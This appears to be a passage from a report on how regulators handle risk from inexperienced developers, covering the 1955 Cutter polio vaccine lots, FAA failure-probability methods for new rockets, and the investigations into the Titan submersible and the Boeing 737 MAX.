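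Weak oversight and missing information best explain how live virus could reach the public. They do not explain why most of it came from Cutter, since the same rules applied to Pitman-Moore. Inexperience, a worse production method and bad luck could each have contributed, but there is too little evidence to tell how much.

### A run of good lots

In May 1955 the government suspended the vaccination programme, inspected the factories and tightened its requirements. Manufacturers now had to test 500 cc of each single-virus batch twice, three days apart, and then 1,500 cc of the final mixture. The government decided to make its requirements legally binding, set up an expert committee to advise on the release of each lot, and assigned a scientist to each of the six companies' plants. In November it added a second filtration step, according to the Chicago Tribune.

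The committee also began to judge the factory and not only the lot, writing that it had been "influenced as much by the plant record for consistency of performance" as by the test results for each lot. If every lot from a factory contains one live particle per litre, about 22% of them will pass a 1,500 cc test by chance, and these are just as dangerous as the ones that fail. Only the factory's record of failures shows the danger, and manufacturers had not previously had to report that record.

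At first the committee had no precise definition of consistency. Cornfield and colleagues proposed releasing a lot only if it belonged to an unbroken run of n lots that had all passed:

**n = log(1 − c) ÷ (v × log(1 − P))**

P is the highest acceptable share of injections with live virus, v is the amount tested from each lot in cc, and c is the required level of confidence. With P at 5 in 100,000, v at 4,500 cc and c at 99%, the run must be about 20 lots long. A factory exactly at the limit would pass each test 80% of the time, so it would have about a 1% chance of passing 20 in a row. The paper reports that this rule broadly matched how the government had recently been accepting and rejecting lots.

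P is a risk limit, and statistics cannot determine what it should be. P cannot be zero, because no amount of testing can rule out live virus. Cornfield and colleagues argued that P had to be far below 25 in 100,000. At that level, if every live particle caused polio, the vaccine would cause about as many cases in a year as it prevented.

All six licensed companies accepted the stricter requirements on 27 May. Even Parke-Davis and Lilly, which had good records, needed new clearance for vaccine the government had already approved. The government also ordered one unused Parke-Davis lot withdrawn. By the end of 1955, it had released 37.5 million cc of vaccine under the new rules, with no known vaccine-related cases. Production methods had improved over the same period, so the tests may not be the only reason.

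The delay also meant that only 6.5 million children had received the vaccine by late summer, instead of the planned 20 million. In upstate New York that season, paralytic polio affected 4.0 per 100,000 vaccinated children and 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated children. If the vaccine explains the whole difference, missing it led to about 17 extra paralytic cases per 100,000 children.

A required run of good lots takes small manufacturers longer to complete, even though the rule is the same for everyone. A factory that makes two lots a week could complete a run of 20 in ten weeks, while one that makes a lot each month would need 20 months. But under the formula, a small manufacturer could meet the same risk limit with a run of nine if it tested 10,000 cc from each lot instead of 4,500.

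## First flights of new rockets: experienced and inexperienced developers

Rockets provide a much larger sample of inexperienced developers than the five vaccine manufacturers do. A launch usually succeeds or fails in public within about an hour, and researchers have records of thousands of launches. Regulators also have reason to study these records, because they must decide whether a new rocket may fly near people before anyone knows how often it fails.

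### Failure rates by experience

The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, published its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) to help developers estimate the chance that a new rocket will fail. The guide used data on launches around the world from 1980 to 2002. Developers with no previous successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. If experience made no difference, a gap this large in favour of the experienced developers would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

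The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft circular from 2025, has newer figures for the first two flights of new rockets by new operators. The FAA sorted these flights into three risk groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the new rocket used a brand-new engine. Cross and Vesely, who worked on risk at NASA, counted a third set of launches in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018). They used the first two flights of each new or significantly modified rocket from 1980 to 2017, all by experienced American developers.

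| Source | Developers | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, 2005 | No earlier success | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| FAA, 2005 | Experienced | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| FAA, 2025 draft | All new operators | 19 of 67 | 28% |
| FAA, 2025 draft | New operators, high-risk group | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| FAA, 2025 draft | New operators, medium-risk group | 4 of 27 | 15% |
| FAA, 2025 draft | New operators, low-risk group | 5 of 26 | 19% |
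| Cross and Vesely | Experienced | 15 of 151 | 10% |

The high-risk group is small, but its failure rate is still clearly higher than the medium-risk group's. The FAA represents the uncertainty in each group's failure rate with a beta distribution, whose shape depends on the numbers of failures and successes. By this method, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between roughly 45% and 90% for the high-risk group, and between roughly 5% and 32% for the medium-risk group. The medium-risk group had a slightly better record than the low-risk group, but the FAA concluded that the two were too similar to treat separately.

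Together, those two groups failed in 9 of 53 flights (17%), so being a new operator does not by itself explain the high-risk group's high failure rate. The FAA describes a "brand new" developer as one with no previous experience and a new engine, which is presumably the high-risk combination. But a new engine would probably make a rocket less reliable whoever built it, so some of the gap may come from the technology rather than the developer's inexperience.

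### How definitions change the rates

Experienced developers failed in 28% of launches by one count and 10% by another, largely because the two counts define their terms differently.

The FAA counted a developer as experienced if it had produced at least one rocket with an estimated failure probability of 33% or less. The FAA used the midpoint of a range of plausible rates as its estimate, because dividing failures by launches would give a rocket with two successful launches a failure probability of zero. The midpoint after two successes in two launches is 28%, so a developer with that record qualified. A developer whose first rocket failed once needed four launches, and one whose rocket failed three times needed ten. Cross and Vesely required five successful launches, regardless of the number of failures.

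Under either definition, developers become experienced by succeeding, so the experienced group may do better partly because it excludes incompetent developers. Bad developers also contribute more launches to the group with no earlier success, because they can fail and try again, while a good developer leaves the group after one launch.

The definition of a new rocket probably matters even more. Cross and Vesely counted a rocket as new if, for example, it had a different upper stage or a different arrangement of boosters, so their data include nine versions of the Atlas V. These versions had much in common, and most of their parts had already flown. Suppose that 30 of the 151 launches were of completely new designs and failed at the FAA's rate of 28%. For the overall failure rate to be 10%, the other 121 would have had to fail at a rate of only about 5.5%.

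Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) lists 52 failures in 795 American orbital flights between 1980 and 2015, or 6.5%. But in only 31 of these, or 3.9% of flights, did the payload fail to reach orbit. Another 13 flights reached the wrong orbit. The remaining eight reached the right orbit, but not as planned or with a damaged payload. This last group includes Columbia's final flight, although all seven astronauts died on the way back.

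The FAA defines a failed flight by danger to the public. A rocket that sheds hazardous debris has failed even if it delivers its satellite, while a satellite that stops working after a perfect launch is only a failed mission. An explosion on the launch pad before liftoff does not count in a rocket's flight history under the 2005 guide, although the FAA wants developers to include such explosions elsewhere in their risk analysis. In May 2026, an engine fault destroyed a New Glenn rocket, made by Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, on its pad. This would not affect New Glenn's failure rate per flight, but it is clearly relevant to whether the rocket is dangerous.

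### Reliability growth

New designs usually become more reliable as engineers fly them, find faults and fix them, a process known as reliability growth. Cross and Vesely illustrated it with a hypothetical rocket from an experienced developer. The two-stage rocket launched on three liquid-fuelled engines and two solid-fuel boosters, and its upper stage had two more engines.

They first estimated how often each kind of part had failed on the first two flights of earlier rockets. First-stage engines had failed twice in 203 uses, or about 1% of the time, so the chance that at least one of three fails is about 2.9%. Upper-stage engines had failed 3 times in 148 uses, which gives 4.0% for two of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that something goes wrong is:

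**P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

Here p₁ to pₙ are the failure probabilities of the individual parts. The total failure probability for the first flight, including the electronics, steering, and separation of the stages and nose cone, was 13.4%. This is higher than the 10% average for new rockets because the hypothetical rocket had more parts than most.

Cross and Vesely then estimated how this figure would fall if the rocket kept flying without a failure. The right-hand column of the table gives the FAA's reference value for a rocket with the same record.

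| Flights so far, all successful | Cross and Vesely's estimate for the next flight | FAA reference value for the next flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | – |
| 1 | 0.070 | – |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.07 |

After ten successful flights, the FAA's estimate of the probability of failure is still more than five times as high as Cross and Vesely's, which is about 1 in 75. The FAA's method uses only the rocket's own record, and ten flights are too few to show that the failure rate is that low. Cross and Vesely could reach such a low estimate because they started from the good record of rockets built by other experienced developers. Their estimates would therefore be too optimistic for a company building its first rocket.

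The estimates closely follow a simple formula, in which n is the number of successful flights so far:

**P(failure on the next flight) ≈ 1 ÷ (7.5 + 6.8n)**

The first success nearly halves the estimate, but the tenth lowers it only from 0.015 to 0.013.

A rocket's estimated chance of failure can fall even if the rocket has not improved. Suppose that half of all new designs fail on 1% of flights, the other half fail on 26%, and no design is ever changed. A design picked at random has a 13.5% chance of failing on its first flight. If its first ten flights succeed, it is probably one of the more reliable designs, so its estimated chance of failing on the next flight drops almost sixfold, to 2.3%.

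Real rockets also seem to improve. In Cross and Vesely's data, failures became less common over a design's first ten flights and then occurred more or less at random. Selection could also explain some of this decline, since a developer is more likely to abandon a rocket that keeps failing.

Gains in reliability are mostly specific to a design, so they can stop or reverse when a developer replaces it. Go and colleagues found that American rockets had design and process errors at a fairly constant rate from 1980 to 2015, and thought this was probably because developers kept changing the rockets. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) put the worldwide failure rate above 5% and found no significant improvement in fifty years. By late November 2026, 8 of that year's 276 orbital launches had failed, a lower rate of 2.9%.

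A developer can keep some of its progress from earlier rockets by reusing their parts. Cross and Vesely supposed that the boosters, upper-stage engines and part of the steering system of their hypothetical rocket came from earlier rockets, and treated these parts as if they had already flown successfully five times. This lowered the estimated chance of failure on the first flight from 0.134 to about 0.09. Reusing parts resembles the US Navy's practice of introducing innovations to submarines in modules.

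### Why component-based models are too optimistic

Engineers often predict a rocket's reliability with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of individual components to estimate the rate for the whole rocket. The usual assessment describes a mature rocket, whose developers have already found most of its design faults, quality-control problems and installation errors. It can therefore understate the failure rate of a first flight by a factor of about ten. Cross and Vesely also combined failure rates, but took them from the early flights of new rockets.

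The assessment may also miss connections between failures. Developers can rarely test a complete rocket under realistic conditions before it flies, so one systematic mistake can affect several parts that the model treats as independent.

The causes of past accidents explain why component failure rates have such limited value. Williams, Ross and Nieberding (2019), in *Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, sorted the root causes of 54 failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large aerospace systems. Human factors, such as inadequate testing and engineering errors, made up 87% of the causes, and hardware failures less than 9%. The random failure of a component was the sole cause in only one case. These proportions depend on the judgement of two co-authors with decades of experience managing launches, and another team might have separated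 human from hardware causes differently.

In 1999, the upper stage of a Titan IVB rocket tumbled and left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had entered an exponent in the flight software as zero instead of one. The people who checked the software did not understand it well enough to notice, and the tests used default values rather than the values for the flight. Staff at the launch site saw something unusual but did not pursue it. No component had worn out or broken, so data on component failures could not have predicted the accident.

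Risk assessments can stay too optimistic for a long time. Williams and colleagues cite assessments of the Space Shuttle made a dozen years after its first launch, when NASA had already lost Challenger. These assessments still put the probability of failure many times lower than NASA calculated after the Shuttle retired.

Cross and Vesely suggested combining the two kinds of estimate:

**p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ**

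Here p₀ is the estimated failure probability of a mature rocket, pₑ is the estimate based on early flights, and f is the share of early problems that probably remain. Suppose p₀ is 0.01 and pₑ is 0.134. A developer with no relevant experience would have an f of 1 and a failure probability of 0.134. If thorough testing and familiar parts reduced f to 0.12, the failure probability would be about 0.025. Choosing f is difficult because a developer can easily persuade itself that its testing has found nearly every problem.

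### Experience without size

Neither the FAA nor Cross and Vesely recorded how many people worked for each developer. Inexperienced developers are probably smaller on average, so their failures could partly reflect a shortage of staff or money. Individual cases can't establish whether they do, but they show that some explanations are too simple.

SpaceX was a new company when it developed its first rocket, Falcon 1, which took four attempts to reach orbit, according to *12 times rockets and spacecraft crashed and burned in 2025* (2025). On the third flight, the first stage still had a little thrust after the stages separated, and it hit the second stage. The Space Review notes that Atlas and Thor rockets had caught up with their own payloads for the same reason about 40 years earlier. Someone in the industry had therefore known about the hazard for decades. A small company can acquire such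 knowledge by hiring the right people or reading old accident reports, without employing thousands of engineers.

Firefly Aerospace, another new American company, had a similar start. Four of the first six missions of its Alpha rocket were unsuccessful, according to Walsh's *Firefly Aerospace Alpha Rocket Fails During Launch*.

Large developers with long records have also had trouble with new rockets. United Launch Alliance (ULA) was formed in 2006 by merging the rocket programmes of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Roulette (2026), in *Rocket from Boeing-Lockheed firm fails mid-flight, destroys payload of Amazon satellites*, reports that ULA had claimed a 100% success rate since it was formed. Its new rocket, Vulcan, first flew in 2024. On 15 November 2026, Vulcan's fifth flight failed about ten minutes after liftoff, destroying 40 satellites. The CBS News report *United Launch Alliance loses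 Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* says the fault occurred during the upper stage's engine burn, but investigators did not immediately know the cause.

Vulcan had problems with its booster nozzles on two earlier flights, both of which delivered their payloads. ULA could count both as successes for its customers, but under the FAA's definition they would be failures if the nozzle problem produced hazardous debris or could have sent the rocket off course on another mission.

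The records are too short for a precise comparison. By the FAA's 2005 method, one failure in five flights gives ULA's Vulcan a reference failure rate of 0.27, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.49. Four failures in six give Firefly's Alpha 0.64, with a range of 0.41 to 0.86. The ranges overlap slightly, and each has a 40% chance of missing the true rate. ULA and Firefly differ in experience and resources as well as size, so even a clear difference in failure rates would not show which of these was responsible.

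The Soviet N-1 is stronger evidence that size and experience are not enough to make a new rocket reliable. The state programme that had launched the first satellite and the first person into space built this huge rocket to send people to the Moon, but all four launches failed. Williams and colleagues scored 21 rocket failures by the number and severity of their human causes, and the N-1 launches scored highest. They chose cases because something had gone wrong, so their list cannot show how often large programmes fail.

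Some of the causes identified seem more likely in small organisations and others in large ones. A start-up is more likely to have too little money and overworked staff, while a large programme has more opportunities for misunderstandings between organisations. But inadequate testing, poor systems engineering, engineering errors and process errors made up 63% of the causes, and a developer of any size can make these mistakes.

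Large and small developers may also depend on the same supplier. Blue Origin makes the engines for New Glenn and for the first stage of ULA's Vulcan. After an engine valve caused New Glenn to explode in May 2026, Blue Origin had to modify the engines it had supplied to ULA. ULA's long experience with other rockets did little to protect it from a fault in another company's new engine.

### Failing on purpose

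Some developers expect their first rockets to fail. They build a prototype quickly, launch it, study what went wrong and try again, instead of looking for every weakness before the first flight. The FAA calls this approach "fail fast, fail forward" and notes that it generally leads to more failures on early flights than the traditional approach of American government programmes.

A high early failure rate may therefore reflect a deliberate choice rather than incompetence. SpaceX continued to accept failures in tests after it had become large and experienced. In January 2025, its giant Starship rocket broke up during a test flight and scattered debris, when the company's older Falcon 9 was the most frequently launched rocket in the world. Comparing the two rockets' early failure rates would be of little use without also considering how SpaceX had chosen to develop them.

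The argument for accepting early failures is that a flight tests the whole rocket at once, under real conditions, and can reveal interactions that engineers would miss on the ground. The argument is strongest when failures are cheap, obvious and far from people. Cutter could not have tested its vaccine this way, because the failures were cases of polio, which appeared only after hundreds of thousands of people had received the vaccine.

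The method also works only if developers learn from their failures. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested this using more than 4,600 launches by nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they found that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They also estimated that after a year, organisations still had 89% of the knowledge gained from failures, but only 34% of the knowledge gained from successes.

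A later paper, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, casts serious doubt on this kind of result. The paper simulated 1,000 events, each with a constant 1% chance of failure, so that no learning could take place. The standard statistical method, which predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures, still showed strong evidence of learning from failure.

The reason becomes clear when the events are divided into runs that each end with a failure. Within a run, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of successes rises, so the failure always comes when the number of successes is highest. In the method's results, accumulated successes therefore appear to cause failure. Because the actual failure rate is constant, a second false effect has to offset the first, and past failures appear to make later ones less likely.

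This report does not reanalyse the launch data, and Madsen and Desai's method may have included controls that reduced the problem. But their result is not reliable enough to show that a company should fail early to become safer. Desai did not recommend this either. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), he advises organisations to study small failures and near misses rather than wait for major ones.

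### One risk limit for every developer

American launch rules do not exempt small developers or set them a different standard. For most purposes, the total risk to the public from a launch must not exceed 0.0001 expected casualties, which means an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. Experience matters only when the developer calculates whether its launch meets this limit:

**expected casualties = probability of failure × average casualties per failure**

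A developer with a new rocket cannot measure the first of these quantities. The rules therefore require the estimate for a rocket with fewer than two flights to take account of earlier rockets that other developers built and launched in similar circumstances. After two flights, the estimate must also take account of the rocket's own record.

Suppose that one developer belongs to the FAA's high-risk group and has to assume a 71% chance of failure, while another belongs to the medium-risk group and can assume 15%. Dividing the limit by each probability gives the number of casualties that the developer can allow per failure:

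| Assumed probability of failure | Average casualties allowed per failure |
|---|---|
| 71% | 0.00014 |
| 31% | 0.00032 |
| 15% | 0.00067 |

The inexperienced developer must therefore make each failure nearly five times less harmful. It could launch from a more remote place, choose a route over the ocean or build a smaller rocket. As a rough illustration, suppose the debris from a failure would injure anyone within a total area of 1,000 square metres. The inexperienced developer could then fly over areas with an average of 0.14 people per square kilometre, and the experienced developer over areas with 0.67.

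The middle row of the table shows what would happen if regulators ignored experience. In 2000 the FAA proposed a fixed failure probability of 31% for the first 15 flights of every new rocket. If a developer with a true failure rate of 71% had used this figure, it could have exposed the public to 0.00023 expected casualties, more than twice the limit. A developer with a true rate of 15% would have had to keep the actual risk below half the limit. The FAA replaced the proposal with a more flexible method in its 2005 guide.

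That method is deliberately cautious about first flights, because it starts from the upper end of the plausible range of failure probabilities for similar developers rather than from their average. With the guide's figures, this gives a failure probability of about 86% for a developer with no earlier success and about 40% for an experienced one. The FAA can then adjust the estimate, for example to reflect the quality of the developer's engineering.

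The result depends heavily on which earlier rockets count as similar, and a developer has an incentive to compare itself with successful ones. The draft circular lists factors such as the type of rocket, the thoroughness of testing, the authority and independence of the safety staff, and how often personnel change. It also calls for statistical evidence that the chosen grouping matters, and a logical reason for it. A developer could not, for instance, justify counting only every fourth flight. But there are so few new rockets that several groupings may be reasonable, and they could give quite different results.

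The draft includes a check on developers whose estimates turn out to be too low. If a rocket fails, its developer counts the flights since the previous failure. It should reconsider its method if this number is less than:

**1 ÷ (1.5 × the assumed probability of failure)**

For a rocket with an assumed failure probability of 8%, the result is 8.3, so two failures within eight flights would prompt a review. The developer cannot keep relying on the good record of similar companies when its own rocket is doing much worse.

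This system rewards developers' experience but not their size, so a small company with a good record can assume a lower chance of failure than a large one that has never built a rocket. The 2005 guide also lets developers take account of their employees' earlier work on launches, so a start-up may benefit from hiring experienced people. The system depends mainly on a record of comparable failures, which regulators of some newer technologies, including AI, do not have.

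Several details may still change. The FAA's draft *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025) was open for comment until 24 September 2025. In April 2026 it was not yet on the agency's list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*. Even a final version would not be legally binding, unlike the underlying rule, Part 450. The FAA (2026) announced in March that Part 450 would apply to all launch licences. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026) describes three further proposals to amend the rule, which were open for comment until 9 December, and a larger overhaul planned for 2027.

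Limiting the risk of each launch also does not limit the total risk. A developer that needs ten test flights to make its rocket work can expose the public to five times as much risk as one that needs two, even if every flight meets the limit. The industry's total risk likewise grows with the number of flights. According to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, the FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035. If each exactly met a limit of 0.0001 expected casualties, there would be an average of one public casualty a year.

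## The Titan submersible and the Boeing 737 MAX: a small and a large developer

Accident investigators can learn more than launch records show about how a dangerous design gets past the people working on it, because they can interview those people and read their messages. Two of the most thorough recent investigations concerned developers of very different sizes. OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, had 15 employees in the spring of 2023, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. That June its submersible *Titan* imploded, killing all five people aboard. Boeing had about 150,000 employees while it was developing the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. At both companies, somebody had questioned the design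 before the first fatal accident.

### An untried hull

At the depth of the *Titanic*, about 3,840 metres, the water pressure is nearly 380 times the air pressure at sea level. Submersibles that go this deep usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the load evenly. OceanGate instead built a carbon-fibre cylinder with walls 12.7 centimetres thick and a titanium dome at each end. Its chief executive preferred carbon fibre because it was light, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). A lighter vessel could carry more people and would not need a specially built ship to launch it. *Titan* had room for five people, while the nine other submersibles that could reach 4,000 metres had room for at most three each.

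Calculations for the first version of the hull predicted that it would survive to about 13,200 metres, but a one-third scale model imploded at about 4,200. The second version was predicted to survive to 7,500 metres. One model of it imploded at 2,800 metres, and OceanGate stopped testing another at 2,500 because it was about to fail. The Canadian investigators give 3,000 and 3,300 metres for these models, still too shallow to reach the *Titanic*. The calculations had assumed that the material was flawless, but it had wrinkles.

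OceanGate then changed the manufacturing process, building up the cylinder in five layers and hardening each one before adding the next. The company and its contractor thought that the small models had exaggerated the wrinkling, and they may have been right. But OceanGate made no model by the new process, only the full-sized hull that carried passengers, so it never found out at what depth such a hull would fail.

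That hull survived a test at the pressure found at 4,200 metres, or 1.09 times the depth of the *Titanic*. An international standard for submersibles calls for a test at 1.25 times the maximum working pressure, which would be the pressure at about 4,800 metres. OceanGate could not test the cylinder at a higher pressure without risking damage to the titanium around the window.

One successful test is also weak evidence of how many dives a hull can survive. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada considers hundreds or even thousands of test cycles normal for such a design. OceanGate originally wanted a hull that would last for 10,000 dives, and it completed 13 dives to the wreck before the accident. Thirteen successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 21% per dive, even assuming that the hull was not wearing out.

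### Refusing outside checks and dismissing objectors

Classification societies are private organisations that set technical standards for ships, examine designs and witness important tests. OceanGate intended to have one of them class *Titan*, but dropped the plan in 2018. Its first director of engineering told investigators that the chief executive was short of money and thought the process would take too long.

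That year, members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, drafted a letter warning that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. Dozens of people in the industry signed it. The society never formally sent the letter, but OceanGate's chief executive saw a copy and told one signatory that classification was too expensive. OceanGate later argued on its website that classification could not ensure safety, because it did not properly assess how people operated a vessel. This was a reason to check operations as well as the hull.

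OceanGate's own director of marine operations also objected. In January 2018 he reported visible pores and separated layers in material cut from the ends of the first full-sized hull. OceanGate dismissed him four days after he discussed the report with the chief executive. He complained to OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, and OceanGate sued him, partly for breaking a confidentiality agreement. He then dropped the complaint. The OSHA investigator could not recall any contact about the case with the US Coast Guard, which was responsible for inspecting passenger submersibles.

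In 2019 an employee found a crack in the same hull, after people aboard had heard cracking sounds on several dives. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's expedition. OceanGate dismissed him soon afterwards, but it cancelled the expedition and eventually scrapped the hull. The hull that imploded was the replacement, so neither man had warned about its particular defects, though both had shown that OceanGate had trouble making sound carbon-fibre cylinders.

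The next director of engineering lost his job in 2021 after disagreements with the chief executive. His successor specialised in software and electronics and had no background in mechanical engineering or materials. The post was vacant by the time of the accident.

### The warning on dive 80

*Titan* had sensors that measured strain (how much the hull deformed under pressure) and others that detected the sound of breaking fibres. On 15 July 2022, as it returned from dive 80, people inside and on a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of noise and a sudden jump in strain. After looking at the data, the chief executive told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens".

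OceanGate plotted the strain against time, which made it hard to compare dives. When the NTSB plotted the same measurements against depth, a change after dive 80 was clear. Up to that dive, strain had risen in a straight line with depth. On the next three dives, some sensors showed a curve near the surface, a sign that layers of the hull had separated. A small company could easily have made this plot, but would have needed somebody who knew how engineers normally test materials.

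The sound sensors did not trigger an alarm on these dives either. OceanGate had set the alarm using data from its earlier hulls and models, which were made by different processes and failed differently. Three of the eight sensors recorded nothing on any of the 2022 dives for which full data survive.

*Titan* went back to the wreck twice that month. OceanGate then left it outdoors in Newfoundland for half a year, including much of the winter, because the company could not afford to ship it home. On the submersible's next deep dive, the hull imploded at 3,363 metres, a depth it had passed many times.

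Investigators disagree about what broke the Titan's hull. The NTSB believes the hull was damaged further after dive 82, possibly by freezing water or rough towing. The Canadian board thinks damage probably accumulated with each dive, and its own study found that towing alone would not have harmed an intact hull. gCaptain reports that the Coast Guard suspected either a glued joint at the front or the carbon fibre near it. The NTSB and the Canadian board agree that OceanGate did not know how strong the hull was.

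The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) summarises an investigation report of more than 300 pages, with 17 safety recommendations. According to The Maritime Executive, the investigators found large differences between OceanGate's written safety procedures and what its staff did. Hiring more people to write procedures would not have solved this problem.

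### How MCAS became dangerous

The 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Its larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to bring the nose down.

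Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only when two kinds of sensor both indicated a problem. One measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the other measured the strong acceleration of a tight turn. MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

In 2016, flight tests showed that the plane also handled poorly at low speed when it was close to stalling, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. A plane can stall at low speed without strong acceleration, so engineers removed strong acceleration as a condition for activating MCAS. They also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect in slower air. MCAS could now move the stabiliser four times as far based on a single angle-of-attack reading. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS would act again a few seconds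 later. After the crashes, the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft and listed the reliance on a single sensor and these repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A higher rating would have required Boeing to protect MCAS against the failure of one sensor.

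### Who knew about it

No single group had all of this information. Boeing engineers asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and in 2016 they asked about repeated activation, but neither question led to a redesign. The House committee found that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. According to AirInsight (2020), an aviation consultancy, the committee concluded that Boeing either dismissed its own staff's safety concerns about MCAS or did not deal with them adequately.

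Knowledge of MCAS was also divided within the FAA. Its flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, but important certification engineers and the specialists who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the change. In March 2016 the training specialists, who believed that MCAS still activated only in rare conditions, agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

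Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need expensive simulator training to fly the MAX, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if they did. In 2013, staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training.

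Most airline pilots therefore first heard of MCAS after a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. A faulty sensor had given a reading about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The same plane had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, but an extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew save it. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing had known this since 2017 and had planned to fix it in 2020.

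After the crash, the FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure, without mentioning MCAS, and Boeing began to change the software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It allowed the planes to keep flying while Boeing worked on the new software. The software was not ready in March 2019, when MCAS caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash six minutes after take-off.

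### When a manufacturer certifies its own design

The FAA cannot employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who act on the FAA's behalf. These employees carry out safety checks that the company would otherwise need from the FAA, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than 50. By November 2016, four months before certifying the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans.

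A good argument for this system is that Boeing's engineers understand its aircraft better than almost any outsider could, so they may catch errors an outsider would miss. The 737 and other Boeing aircraft also had good safety records under earlier forms of delegation, so delegation does not always lead to disaster.

But the members of the unit depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents reported pressure from the company that could interfere with their work for the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing's structure did not "ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent". The unit therefore probably lacked the independence that standards such as IEC 61508 require of in-house assessors.

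Delegation also depends on the regulator knowing which parts of a design are dangerous, so that it can certify those itself. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that a panel of international aviation authorities found the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel also thought the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the panel found Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately. If a manufacturer makes a new function sound minor, the regulator is more likely to delegate its certification, and then less likely to discover that the function is not minor.

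Congress tightened the delegation system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and the FAA can fine managers who interfere with delegated staff. These rules may not be enough if the relationship between Boeing and the FAA stays the same. The Senate Commerce Committee, whose staff had interviewed whistleblowers, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests took place after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

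### The two failures side by side

The table follows both flaws from the original assumption to the last chance to prevent deaths.

| | OceanGate's *Titan* | Boeing's 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken assumption | The hull would be nearly as strong as calculated and would give warning before it failed | Pilots would correct a false activation within seconds |
| Early evidence against it | Models failed before reaching the *Titanic*'s depth | A test pilot took more than ten seconds |
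| Who could have caught the flaw | A materials engineer or a classification society | Anyone reviewing the whole function after the 2016 changes |
| Who knew of a problem | The chief executive, several senior employees and outside experts | Several groups, each with part of the information |
| Who could stop the work | In practice, only the chief executive | Senior managers at Boeing, and the FAA |
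| What silenced or blocked warnings | Dismissals, a lawsuit and resignations | Missing documents, pressure on delegated staff and the wish to avoid training |
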